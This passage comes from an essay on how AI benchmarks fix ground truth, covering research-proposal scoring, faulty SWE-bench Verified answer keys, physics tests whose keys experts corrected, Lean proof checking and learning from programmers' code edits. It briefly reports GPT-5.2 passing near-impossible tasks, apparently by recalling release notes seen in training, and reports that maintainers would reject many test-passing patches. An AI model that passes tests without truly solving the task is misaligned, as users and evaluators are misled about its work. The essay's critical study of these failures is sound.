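The gap shows that the models were worse at predicting what researchers prefer. The answer key does not record how any of the proposals turned out, so the models may not have been worse at recognising good research. A model that predicted the results better than the researchers did would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had given a considered opinion, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 did little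 reasoning and could not search the web.

The models did make one mistake by the researchers' own standard. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they had the same instructions as the human scorers not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

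Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17 per cent of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, one researcher did not know about earlier work. A colleague can correct such mistakes by pointing to the text or the earlier paper, which supports the causal claim that other people help us get things right. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. An experiment could in principle settle those disagreements.

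In a further 21 per cent, the researchers disagreed about how much weight to give a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality. No experiment would show which weighting was right, so on this part of what makes a proposal better, an answer key may only be able to record what people prefer.

### Answer keys that were wrong

People help to set ground truth even in programming, which seems to need less human judgement because a computer can run the code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model has to fix each problem without seeing the tests, and succeeds if its code passes all of them. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research organisation, 93 software developers helped to check the set, and three reviewed each problem. Epoch AI previously estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems contained errors, and now labels the benchmark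 "Flawed".

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent), which means at least 16 per cent of SWE-bench Verified is seriously faulty.

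One task was to make a program show certain information in its diagrams. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a model could solve the problem and still fail because it gave its function another name. In another task, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three although the description covered only one.

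The computer correctly reported which solutions passed. The engineers found the errors by comparing the tests with what somebody had asked for. Running the code takes opinion out of the grading, but people still have to judge whether the tests fit the task.

Passing the tests was not always a good sign either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes, which the model had apparently seen in training. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers of three of the projects reviewed solutions that had passed the tests and would not have accepted many of them.

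Physicists found errors in their own answers in a similar way. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts, each with a known answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, got 49 right. Its score looked lower at first because several more of its answers differed from the key. When the experts re-examined those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and their corrected answers matched Astra's.

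The physicists changed the key because they had found mistakes in their calculations. The mistakes were there before Astra disagreed, and a colleague or a second attempt could have revealed them too. That holds even if Astra's answers mattered only because the physicists took them seriously, as Fenoglio could argue from the view that a model's output counts only if people take it up.

This way of finding errors would have missed any mistake that Astra and an expert both made, because their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look again. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, so the answer key may not have been fully independent of the model.

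A grading program can mark a correct answer wrong even when the answer key is right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examines 100 questions from another physics test, PHYBench. After up to five attempts at each, a model still had 56 answers marked wrong. Three of these were the model's mistakes, 13 came from errors in the test, and 40 came from the grading program, which could reject an answer equivalent to the one in the key. (For example, sin 2x and 2 sin x cos x are the same function.) After corrections, the model's average score rose from 26.5 to 90.2 per cent. Chandra and colleagues largely avoided the problem of equivalent answers by asking for numbers instead of formulas.

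In all these cases, people accepted a key and later decided it was wrong. They gave reasons, such as an unmentioned function name or a slip in a calculation, rather than just counting how many people now disagreed. So the people who make these tests do not treat "correct" as meaning "matches the key".

That is evidence about how people use the word. Like the majority-vote experiments, it cannot settle what truth is, because Peirce would have expected investigators to make these corrections.

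### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof checker such as Lean leaves much less to human judgement. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions and earlier results, no matter how many mathematicians already believe the conclusion. Chandra and colleagues mention that AI agents have recently solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, for which OpenAI also published a formal proof.

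Formal checking can also expose mistakes in proofs that mathematicians accepted long ago. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, more than most mathematicians could check themselves. The formalization exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, and the faulty steps were invalid even though experts had accepted them.

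However, as with the problems translated for AlphaProof, a proof checker does not test whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody writes it in Lean but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The formal statement is then easy to prove, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. For example, 10 is 1 + 9. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not establish Goldbach's conjecture.

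Real mistakes are harder to spot. Lean's natural numbers do not include negatives, and by convention 3 − 5 is 0. A formula that uses subtraction can therefore look right but mean something its author did not intend.

Mathematicians can test a definition by working out some of its consequences. With the bad definition of a prime, they could prove that 9 is prime, and would see at once that something was wrong. They can also read the definitions without reading the proof, which saves a lot of work when the proof is thousands of pages long. But they still have to compare the formal definition with what they mean by "prime" themselves, because no checker can do that.

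The social view is more plausible about what a conjecture states than about whether a proof of it works. Which statement people call Goldbach's conjecture depends on how mathematicians use "prime". But once they have fixed the statement and the rules, they don't decide whether a proof follows those rules. Kripke's sceptic would still ask what fixes the meaning of the rules, but that question is just as hard for a community as for one mathematician with a computer.

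### Learning from users' corrections

Most work people give to AI agents has neither a proof checker nor a complete set of tests. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that suggests code as programmers at Tencent Cloud type. They had no automatic way to tell whether a suggestion was right, so their ground truth was the code the programmer finally left in place.

When the system makes a suggestion, it records the text before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer opens another file or changes the surrounding text, then saves the text now between those two passages. A second language model shortens this to the piece the programmer needed at the time, and further checks remove samples with obvious faults, such as invalid code or exposed passwords. The suggestion model then trains to produce the code that remains.

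Over five months, the share of the model's suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0 to 37.6 per cent, so the model had not just learned one group's habits. The share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent inside the company, which suggests that the model did not raise its acceptance rate by making only safe suggestions.

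It is unclear whether these corrections count as grounded rewards in Silver and Sutton's sense. Dong and colleagues argue that programmers keep fixing the code until it works because they are responsible for the result. A correction made after the programmer runs the code and sees it fail carries information about what happened, while one made before running the code reflects only the programmer's opinion about what would happen.

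The system also learns from suggestions that programmers accept unchanged. If a programmer accepts a line with a hidden fault, that line becomes ground truth, and training makes the model more likely to suggest it again. This is less dangerous than letting a model grade itself by majority vote, because programmers do reject suggestions. But Dong and colleagues admit that the final code may be a temporary "compromise", such as a quick fix, and say they need a better way to assess the code's quality.

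The acceptance rate would not reveal this problem, because it too depends on what programmers approve of. A higher rate shows that they and the model agree more often, which is useful to know about a tool meant to save typing. But the interactions last minutes or hours, so a fault that crashes the program a month later would appear only after they end, like the effects of the slow toxin in the mushroom. To find it, somebody would have to keep watching the program after the programmer had accepted the code.
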